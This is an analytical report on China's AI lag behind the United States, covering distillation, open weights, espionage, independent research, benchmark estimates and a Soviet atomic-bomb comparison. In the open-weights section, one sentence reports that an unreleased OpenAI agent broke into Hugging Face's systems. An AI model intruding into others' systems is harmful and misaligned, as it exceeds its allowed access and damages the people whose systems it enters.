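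Chinese military researchers use distillation as well. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports on a review of more than 80 papers and patents by Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. A military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing wanted help with sensitive source code but considered foreign models unsuitable for classified material. It therefore had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries to run entirely inside Chinese military networks. Other teams used distillation to shrink image-recognition models to fit on drones, which is ordinary engineering and need not involve an American teacher model. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so these papers show how armed forces get small, specialised tools but provide little evidence on whether China could copy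 a breakthrough on the scale of superintelligence.

### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of words and word fragments from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also alleged that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

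An American official made the same case to Reuters, calling industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap between Chinese and American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, telling Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot had denied in July that it built K3 by distillation. Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique. AsiaOne reports that they told their American counterparts they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

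In February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By September it was attributing more than 151 million to Alibaba alone over three months, as ThePrint reported. But the number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a company learned. The Shanghai team needed only a few thousand answers. In the February figures, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000, under 1 percent of the total, yet DeepSeek's models had caused the alarm in Washington a year earlier.

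Some of the agencies' details also conflict with the models' release dates. NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and the two American models weren't released until August and September of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but DeepSeek couldn't have used either American model to train the original R1.

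The events of autumn 2026 offer a better test, because American companies made distillation harder and Chinese companies felt it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. According to one insider, improved safeguards against distillation were part of the reason for the delay, and Z.ai had hoped to finish by the end of the year. So the safeguards, together with whatever else went wrong, had cost it a month or two. The same person thought that new American limits on renting chips abroad could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model whose new design, the company says, matches models three or four times as large. (A parameter is one of the numbers that make up a model's weights.)

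All of this evidence comes from anonymous sources and a company's own description of its product. It suggests that distillation matters a good deal to Chinese developers, since losing access slowed them down. But it doesn't fit well with the claim that distillation is the core of their work, because losing access should then have hurt them more. The safeguards still let some distillation through, though, so a complete cut-off might do more damage.

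The dispute affects how secure China's expectation of catching up is. Suppose China's leaders think distillation has a 70 percent chance of letting them catch up, and that their own research has a 30 percent chance if distillation fails. Their overall chance is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 79 percent. If the American companies blocked distillation completely, that chance would drop to 30 percent, which is below the 37 percent threshold for attacking in the earlier example. If Chinese research alone had a 60 percent chance, blocking distillation would lower the overall chance from 88 percent to 60, and the leaders would still hold back. So the United States can take away much of China's confidence by guarding its models if the American official is right about China's progress, but not if the insiders are.

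### Open weights

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. A few years ago, Chinese developers gained access to American advances this way by building on Meta's Llama models, which were then among the best available. Now the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *China Just Dropped Another Bomb on America's Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot says this would make it the largest open-weight model so far. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reports that it trailed only the two newest American models on one independent ranking.

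China therefore gains less from this route than it used to. It can still download open American models, and one of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, is among the models that the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Moonshot of distilling. China benefits more from its laboratories learning from each other. Moonshot, for example, adapted the design of its earlier model Kimi K2 from DeepSeek's V3. When one Chinese company publishes an advance, the others can be working with it within days, whereas the leading American companies mostly keep their advances from one another.

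Open weights are much more useful to countries that lag behind both the United States and China, such as Russia. These countries don't need a leading laboratory, because they can use the models that Chinese developers publish. Their lag behind the United States is the Chinese developers' lag plus the short delay before the weights are released. Moonshot planned a delay of less than two weeks for K3, which it announced in mid-July with a promise to release the weights by July 27.

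Downloading the model costs almost nothing, but running it requires chips. K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 18 of them could barely hold one copy. Three standard servers with eight chips each would leave some memory for running it. A government with 300 such chips could run about a dozen copies, each serving many users at once.

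A state with only enough chips to run a dozen copies of K3 could use them to help its intelligence analysts and programmers, and to carry out fairly ambitious cyber operations. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) recounts how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used Z.ai's GLM 5.2 to defend itself after an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into its systems. Attackers could use such a model too. But a dozen copies could not do the work of a large research laboratory, and training a successor to K3 would take thousands of chips running for months, so the state would have a recent model but could not improve it very far.

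The United States cannot close this route. American officials have considered banning Chinese open models, and Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, links their concern to the growing use of these models overseas. But a ban would apply only to Americans, and *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* points out that everyone else could keep downloading the models. The publisher could stop releasing new models, and Beijing could order it to stop, but neither can take back models already released. Russia could therefore be sure of keeping K3. However, it's hard to imagine a Chinese government publishing the weights of a system it believed would decide the balance of power.

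### Espionage

A spy could steal a laboratory's model weights or its research ideas, which are useful in different ways. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without knowing how the developer trained it. They can also remove its safeguards and distil from it without limit, since the developer can't cut off access. Even a very large model would fit on a portable drive. But stolen weights don't include the training data or methods, so they are of limited help in building the next model, and they lose value whenever the leader releases something better.

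A lagging state could obtain the idea behind a breakthrough instead of the trained model. The idea can be much smaller than the model and might be explained in a conversation, and every engineer who changes jobs takes some of it along, legally or not. The state would still have to train its own model, which takes months and a lot of chips, but a good idea improves every model it builds afterwards.

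The documented cases of theft concern know-how. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential documents about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while building ties with Chinese technology companies. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of their technology, but didn't reach the systems where the company kept its models. OpenAI believed the hacker had no connection to a foreign government.

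No foreign state is publicly known to have stolen a leading American model's weights. This is weak evidence that none has, because a successful thief would keep quiet and the victim might never notice. The distillation campaigns are slightly better evidence, because Alibaba would have had little reason to send Claude 151 million queries if it already had the weights. However, Chinese intelligence could have had them and not shared them with a commercial company.

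Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that theft makes a decisive lead unlikely. They suggest that AI progress may be fairly continuous. If so, a state with AI at capability level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29, so the leader would need to get far ahead to have a decisive lead. They add that companies cannot currently stop a capable state from stealing their models. AI companies generally rate at level two or three on a common five-level security scale, where level five means protection against a top-priority effort by the best-resourced states. Reaching level four or five would be hard, and a few months of quick fixes would be very unlikely to achieve it. A rival can therefore keep catching up by stealing the leader's models before the gap becomes decisive.

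The argument holds only if the thief is skilled enough to use the model and improve it. China clearly is and many states aren't, although *Against racing to AGI* raises the possibility that AI itself will soon supply some of the missing expertise. A more serious problem is that one theft closes the gap only until the leader advances again. To keep up, a rival would have to steal repeatedly from a victim with growing reason to watch for it. A state that can steal a model this year also may not be able to steal the one that matters. Soviet spies obtained American atomic secrets during the Second World War, but Soviet leaders could not have been certain beforehand that they would.

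Only the laboratories can close off espionage, probably with government help, and doing so would take years and slow their research. This route is therefore likely to stay open for some time, but a lagging state would be unwise to rely on it for its survival.

### Independent research

The lagging state's own scientists may reach the same result without copying anyone. Researchers in both countries read the same papers, come from the same universities and work on the same obvious problems, so they often have similar ideas at about the same time. The lagging state's scientists also have the advantage of knowing that the result is possible, which the leader's scientists didn't know beforehand.

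Learning which approach worked can make up for a moderate shortage of computing power, but not for a severe one. Suppose there are ten plausible ways to achieve a breakthrough, only one works, and the leader needs two months to test each. The leader will take 11 months on average to find the right one. If the follower then learns which one worked, it has to run only that test. With a third of the leader's computing power, the test might take six months. With a tenth, it would take 20 months, longer than the leader's average search.

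A follower can learn which approach worked from published papers, and a product launch often gives a strong hint. *Against racing to AGI* also cites an argument by Brundage and Werner that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up to it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that this might stop being true if AI systems start discovering much more efficient training methods.

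DeepSeek's R1 is the best-documented case of a Chinese laboratory reproducing an American advance. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which worked through a long chain of reasoning before it answered. OpenAI hid the full reasoning from users and didn't publish its training recipe, but it did reveal that it had used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, and that the model did better when it had longer to think. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model 69 days after OpenAI's preview. It released R1, which roughly matched o1 on mathematics, on January 20, 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's preview. Moonshot, another Chinese laboratory, published a reasoning model on the same day.

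The interval of just over four months starts at OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI presumably had the method for some time before then, so the true lag was longer.

NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek also used distilled data to train R1, so the model's independence is in dispute. DeepSeek's paper offers some evidence that the central idea didn't depend on distillation. The company trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without showing it any worked solutions. The model attempted problems many times, a program checked the final answers, and training favoured the attempts that succeeded. Its score on the mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. Researchers at Berkeley soon got a similar effect in a very small model on a number puzzle. R1-Zero's starting model may still have been trained on some American models' outputs from the internet, and DeepSeek may have distilled other skills for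 the final R1. But the reasoning method worked for others too, and DeepSeek found it within months of learning that something like it existed.

DeepSeek's costs are disputed too. It put the cost of training V3, the model on which it built R1, at about $5.6 million. The NSA, CISA and the FBI call that figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. The figure also covers only the final training run, not the earlier experiments or the purchase of the chips. Reproducing an advance was cheap for DeepSeek partly because it already had thousands of Nvidia chips and a strong team.

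The leader can slow this route by publishing less and restricting chips, but it can't close it, because Chinese scientists could still arrive at the same idea themselves. However, the lagging state can't count on a result by a given date. Four months was enough for a method that turned out to be simple, but a breakthrough that depended on a long series of unpublished discoveries, or on an enormous training run, could take years.

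### What the routes have in common

Developers combine these routes. The Shanghai team distilled an American model into a Chinese open-weight one, and DeepSeek may have mixed its own discoveries with distilled data. Combining routes makes the expectation of catching up more robust than relying on one would, because a developer that loses one route can use another, as Moonshot did when it switched teacher models.

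| Route | What the follower gets | How soon | Who can close it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distillation | Many of the teacher's skills, in a somewhat weaker model | Weeks to months after the leader's release | The leading companies, if they all act |
| Open weights | A finished model, as good as the publisher allows | Days after publication | The publisher, for future models only |
| Espionage | The leader's own model, or its methods | At once for weights, months for ideas | The laboratories, over several years |
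| Independent research | The method, and the ability to build on it | About four months for R1, possibly years | Nobody completely |

These routes supply knowledge or a model, but not the compute to use it at scale. Kimi K3 is the strongest recent example of Chinese developers closing in on the leaders. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports that Nvidia chips in data centres outside China were decisive for its development. According to The Business Times, Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, would expect the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Z.ai is less vulnerable to such a loss because it has begun using its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. For a government deciding whether it can risk waiting, the supply of chips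 may therefore matter more than access to any particular American model.

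## How far behind is China, and does it expect to catch up?

Estimates from 2026 put China's lag in AI between a couple of weeks and 18 months. Some of the spread reflects real change, because Chinese developers released several strong models during the year, but much of it comes from differences in what people measured. Chinese leaders can see most of the same estimates as everyone else, and could find support in them for a wide range of beliefs about how far behind China is.

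### Epoch AI's two estimates

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fits a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each AI model together, so that AI models can be compared even though few have been run on every test and some tests are far harder than others. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores about 126. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

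For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese score so far and finds the last date on which the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag is the time since that date. The longest lag was 14 months, the time between GPT-4's release and May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed it. The shortest was four months and the average was seven. No Chinese model held the top score at any point in the data, which seem to end in December 2025. Chinese developers still hadn't passed o3 by then, a model OpenAI had released in April.

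Epoch AI later compared open-weight models with closed ones for January to May 2026 and found that the open models lagged by four months. This is close to comparing China with the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed.

The drop in Epoch's estimates from seven months to four doesn't necessarily mean that China's lag shrank, because Epoch also changed its rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This rule favors the follower. When Epoch instead required the open model's actual score to be higher, the estimated lag rose to six months. Epoch had also estimated a lag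 of three months for open models between January 2023 and October 2025, so the lag may have grown slightly.

The capability gap in early 2026 averaged eight points, which Epoch compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. So the same test results could support a lag of four, six or eight months.

### Public and private tests

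The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It found the model about as capable as GPT-5, and so about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek had reported results roughly level with those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were then about two months old.

CAISI borrowed its method from the design of school examinations. Each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model gets the question right is

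1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI chose the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then put the models on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 got 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 got 999 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed more than nine times in ten.

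The size of the gap varied greatly from one test to another:

| Test | Questions public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Drawn from a public platform | 71% | 46% | 32% |
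| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | Mostly not | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |

The two software tests are the most informative. DeepSeek V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 percentage points on the public one and by 34 on the private one. Public questions can leak into a model's training data, and developers can tune it to do well on well-known tests. Epoch also thinks open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more for the public ones.

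But tuning may not be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek V4 also did badly on the hacking puzzles, which come from a public platform. The tests where it fell behind mostly require a model to work through a long or unfamiliar problem. Good models already score near the maximum on the tests where it kept up, and a test on which they all score above 90 percent can't reveal much of a gap.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warns that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening while an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis shows it roughly steady. The suspicion is reasonable, but CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one public test to check that it was running the model properly. I'd give CAISI's figure of eight months more weight than DeepSeek's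 figure of two.

### One skill or many

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 model revived the argument over how far China lags behind the U.S. in AI. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that it had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The article's headline puts the new gap at a couple of weeks.

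In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated that Moonshot's K3 lagged by about a month and a half on Artificial Analysis' index and about five months on a preliminary version of Epoch's. Artificial Analysis gives 58 percent of the weight to agent tasks and fairly short coding problems, which K3 handles well. Epoch's index also includes difficult research mathematics, where K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older. Moonshot's announcement compared the models on 35 tests, 24 of which covered images or agent tasks and none of which covered cyberattacks, biology or chemistry.

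*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American testing institutes, covers part of what Moonshot left out. The institutes tested whether K3 could turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32 percent overall but never reached the most serious stage, running its own code on the target. The best American models reached that stage on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 got to step 17 and the best American models got to step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models finished it six and seven times.

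The institutes call these results preliminary, and the simulated network had no defenders. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison is with what the US government could use, not what the public can buy. That is the right comparison for a government worried about war. Hacking also matters more to such a government than most other skills, because cyberattacks are one way a leader might gain a decisive advantage. K3 could be six weeks behind at office work but much further behind at hacking. However, *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the British institute found the gap in cyber ability between open and closed models shrank during 2026.

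### Gaps measured in percentages

The smallest estimates of China's gap with the United States are percentages. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March and said the gap had "effectively closed". According to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), the figure comes from a leaderboard on which Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, about 40 more than the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0.

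A percentage of such a score means very little, because these leaderboards usually work like chess ratings, where only the differences between scores matter. If the organisers added 1,000 points to every model's score, the gap would fall to 1.6 percent without any model changing. On a chess-style scale, a 40-point deficit means that the Chinese model would win about 44 percent of head-to-head comparisons. The models are close by this measure, but it reflects which answers people prefer, and most people don't ask questions hard enough to separate the best models. By the same measure, DeepSeek's R1 was only 0.4 percent behind in February 2025, so the American lead grew over the following year, according to the Stanford figures.

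Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, also measures the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that this gap averaged 10 to 15 percent over the year before June 2026, when it fell to 6 percent. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that it fell to about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The decline is good evidence that Chinese models improved quickly, but the size of the gap is harder to interpret. If the leader scores 98 percent on a test and the follower scores 95, the gap is about 3 percent, but the follower makes two and a half times as many mistakes.

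### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced an improved version of K3 on October 23, 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the model 55 points and ranks it fourth on the firm's index. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it overtook GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released only in September. Artificial Analysis expected the gap between the best open and closed models to shrink from 12 points to 3 once Moonshot published the weights.

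Six weeks later the gap looked large again. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives the model 46 to 47 points on the same index, 11 or 12 behind the leading closed models. New American releases could explain a wider gap, but not the drop in Kimi's own score. Artificial Analysis may have changed the tests in its index, or EconoTimes may have made a mistake. EconoTimes also cites a newer tracker, the Progress Index, on which K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of an earlier American model. Amazon's Ergo took 177 days to match Claude Fable 5, so an American company with plenty of chips can apparently lag as far behind the frontier as a Chinese start-up.

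The favorable evidence on K3.1 Pro therefore suggests a lag of about three months, and nobody seems to have published a CAISI-style evaluation to compare it with. The lag may grow. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

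All of these comparisons cover only released models. American companies hold back some of their strongest models, so the true lag is longer than the comparisons show. But the comparisons can also overstate the lag. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights. The Chinese government could therefore have access to a more dangerous version than the one outsiders can test.

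### How long catching up would take

Nearly all of these are calendar lags, which measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A government deciding whether to wait needs to know the catch-up time, which can be longer. Scaling01 estimated that K3 was about five months behind on Epoch's index. It also estimated that, on current trends, no Chinese model would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, until March 2027. That is a wait of 11 months, with a plausible range of about 9 to 14.

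The long-run forecasts differ even more. If scaling01's trend lines continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis' index but would never catch up on Epoch's. Both forecasts extend short trends much further than the data justify, but a Chinese official could cite a credible chart to support either one.

The length of the lag matters mostly because of lock-in. In the worked example, a government that was 90 percent confident of catching up could tolerate a 22 percent chance of lock-in each month if the lag were four months, 11 percent if it were eight months, and 8 percent if it were 11 months.

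### What Chinese researchers and officials say

Chinese experts disagree about the lag roughly as much as foreigners do. Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Liang, DeepSeek's founder, put the lag at six to 18 months and blamed a shortage of computing power, not of talent.

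Both men had an audience in mind. China Daily is a state newspaper aimed at foreigners, and its editors like good news about Chinese technology. Liang runs an AI company that needs more chips, so he has an obvious reason to stress the shortage. Still, he probably knows the state of Chinese AI as well as anyone, and the upper end of his range is worse than anything CAISI has reported. The cause he gives also matters for how long the lag might last. China could train and recruit people if it were short of talent, but to get more chips it needs its own factories to catch up or its rival to relent.

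Other Chinese experts distinguish between matching foreign AI and originating breakthroughs. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy for information technology, said that Chinese models now matched foreign ones in basic abilities but were weaker at demanding reasoning and at using software tools, and that China still lagged in original innovation. Yu also complained that Chinese AI chips use incompatible software, so developers waste time adapting their models to each one. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, wants China to originate more breakthroughs instead of improving on existing approaches. Xi Jinping had similarly told the Politburo in April 2025 that China still had weaknesses in basic theory and in core technologies such as advanced chips.

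So these experts seem to expect China to stay close behind, but they are less sure that it will take the lead. In Bas and Coe's model, the belief that it will take the lead would be more reassuring.

Confidence can also change quickly. After K3's success in July, Chinese companies released only minor models for two months while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released one flagship after another. A Chinese commentator, 佘 (2026), writes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (roughly, "After two quiet months, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face for Chinese models?") that people had believed K3 cut the lag from more than a year to about four months. During the quiet months they asked whether Chinese models were finished, and some decided that the earlier progress had all been distillation. The commentator, who had written a triumphant article about K3, worried about being proved wrong. After K3.1 Pro came out,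 the same writer announced in English that "China is back".

These were the opinions of members of the public who follow AI closely, and a government with its own technical advisers may change its mind less easily. But if officials' confidence shifts even half as much, one quarter of slow progress could lead a state already close to attacking to do so.

Chinese commentators also distrust American motives in AI policy. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) relayed a report from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times on the American debate in September 2026 over whether to slow AI development. Chinese experts said that both camps wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance. *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, is similarly critical of the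 American campaign against distillation. It calls distillation a widely accepted technique that American companies have recast as a security threat.

People who think this way may believe Chinese engineers can close the gap and still fear lock-in, because they expect the United States to do whatever it takes to stop China from catching up.

The largest gap in this evidence is that the experts are talking about ordinary progress. Zhang's estimate of two to three months is, in Zhang's words, about one model generation. A Chinese adviser could be 95 percent sure that China will match next spring's American chatbot by next summer, yet have no opinion about whether it could match a system that improves itself every week. Only the second question bears directly on whether China would attack to prevent superintelligence.

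### Why has China held back so far?

As far as is publicly known, China hasn't attacked an American AI project. One possible reason is that it expects to catch up. But China would also hold back if its leaders doubted that superintelligence was near, if they trusted their nuclear weapons to protect them whatever happened in AI, or if they thought the contest was about using AI rather than building the best model.

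Peace alone can't show which of these explanations is right, because all of them predict it. Suppose an analyst initially thinks that the expectation of catching up and disbelief in superintelligence are equally likely to be the reason. If the chance of peace up to now was 98 percent under the first explanation and 99.9 percent under the second, years of peace would lower the analyst's probability for the first only from 50 percent to 49.5 percent. Nuclear powers almost never attack each other's territory, so China's restraint hardly needs a special explanation yet.

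A lot of evidence suggests that China cares about AI adoption. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes national programmes, including the current "AI Plus" initiative, to bring AI into factories, hospitals, laboratories, schools and government offices. The government's 2025 plan for AI Plus aims to have AI agents and smart devices in use across more than 70 percent of the relevant market by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a US congressional commission, similarly contrasts American laboratories' bet on enormous computing power with a Chinese system built around open models and rapid deployment.

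A state competing over AI adoption needs good models but has little reason to panic if a rival's are somewhat better. Bombing the rival's data centres would not help it sell more of its own products, such as industrial robots. But China may not have chosen this contest freely. According to DW, Chinese companies turned to "good enough" open models when American controls cut them off from the best chips. If so, the emphasis on adoption may reflect a lack of chips, and China's leaders might prefer to race for superintelligence if they had the hardware.

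Some official behaviour is hard to explain if China is competing only to get its AI widely adopted. Since June 2026, Chinese officials have discussed restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. One option is to keep the most capable future models within China. A government that only wanted the world to use Chinese AI would have no reason to do this. But the officials haven't decided anything, and they could simply be copying American policy or protecting their companies' income.

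Doubt about superintelligence would explain the most with the fewest assumptions. Mazarr describes Chinese experts who, for now, see no moment of profound disadvantage coming, which supports this explanation. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that at a forum in Hong Kong on December 2, 2026, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, rejected calls from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down. Gao said that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI because of "one concern or another", which also supports this explanation.

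A government that feared American superintelligence and had lost hope of matching it should have welcomed any talk of slowing down. Gao's answer is evidence that the Chinese government does not hold both views, but it could equally mean that China expects to catch up or that it doubts superintelligence is coming. Gao may also have assumed that the Americans would not really slow down, or would use an agreement to hold China back.

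Spending is also ambiguous evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. According to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford report, private AI investment in the United States was $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times the Chinese figure. Chinese leaders would presumably try harder to close that gap if they thought that whoever got superintelligence first would rule the world. But the comparison leaves out Chinese state funds, and more money wouldn't have bought chips that Washington refused to sell.

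China's confidence in its nuclear arsenal is the hardest explanation to test. China was building hundreds of new missile silos by 2021, before the current AI boom, so its larger arsenal can't be a response to fear of superintelligence. But it may be why Chinese leaders don't feel much of that fear.

These explanations can all be true together, and some depend on each other. Adopting AI across the economy requires models that are nearly up to date, so a strategy of adoption relies on fast-following. But they imply different things about what would make China more dangerous:

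| If China holds back because it... | its restraint should weaken when... |
| --- | --- |
| expects to catch up | the lag grows, or the United States closes a route to copying |
| doubts that superintelligence is near | AI visibly speeds up AI research and Chinese advisers begin to warn about it |
| trusts its nuclear forces | AI threatens to find its submarines and missiles or disable its command systems |
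| sees a contest of adoption | hardly ever, since force would not help it win |

The slump of autumn 2026 was a small test of the first row. Confidence fell, at least among commentators, and no known Chinese attack followed. But the slump lasted only two months, commentators can't order an attack, and successful sabotage could look like an equipment failure. A longer test would compare periods when Chinese confidence fell while belief in superintelligence stayed the same. If warnings to Washington, hacking of AI laboratories and military planning against data centres all increased in those periods, that would suggest the expectation of catching up restrains China. The test would have to count theft separately from sabotage, because a state that still hopes to catch up steals models, while one that has given up has more reason to sabotage them.

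Outsiders can observe very little of what China's leaders believe about their position in AI. The best evidence is in intelligence assessments and war plans, which governments keep secret. Public statements mostly come from scientists and company heads, who may not know what the leadership thinks. Even an honest speech by Xi about how far China is behind the frontier would leave out the estimate that matters, which is how likely he thinks China would be to recover if the Americans built superintelligence first.

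## Did the expectation of catching up restrain the Soviet Union after 1945?

Historians know far more about what Joseph Stalin believed in the 1940s than outsiders know about Xi Jinping's views on AI, because Russia released many nuclear records after the Cold War. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own 49 months later, on August 29, 1949. In between, Stalin expected to catch up and didn't attack, but it is much harder to show that he held back because he expected to catch up.

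### What Moscow knew

Soviet physicists were not far behind when the war interrupted them. David Holloway, a leading historian of the Soviet programme, says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that two of them had calculated by 1941 that about 10 kilograms of material would be enough for a bomb. Germany invaded that June and the work largely stopped. In October a Soviet agent in London sent Moscow the secret report that had persuaded Churchill to build a bomb. Nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small project in 1942 under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. In May 1945, Kurchatov and Beria were still asking for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory.

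By then Soviet spies had much better information. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, had passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The National Security Archive's *Letter from the USSR People’s Commissar for State Security* (1945) shows that by July 10 Beria's agents knew that the first test was imminent, that the bomb had a five-kilogram plutonium core, and how much plutonium and uranium the Americans had made. They had the test date wrong by six days and expected an explosion a quarter to a third of its actual size.

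Even so, Stalin and his closest colleagues did not grasp how important the bomb would be in international politics until Hiroshima, according to a Carnegie Corporation review (1995) of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's highest priority. *Notes on the discussion between I.V. Kurchatov* (1946), which Kurchatov wrote after a meeting in January, records Stalin's instructions to work quickly and crudely and not to look for cheap methods. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, in a country that had recently lost 26 or 27 million people in the war.

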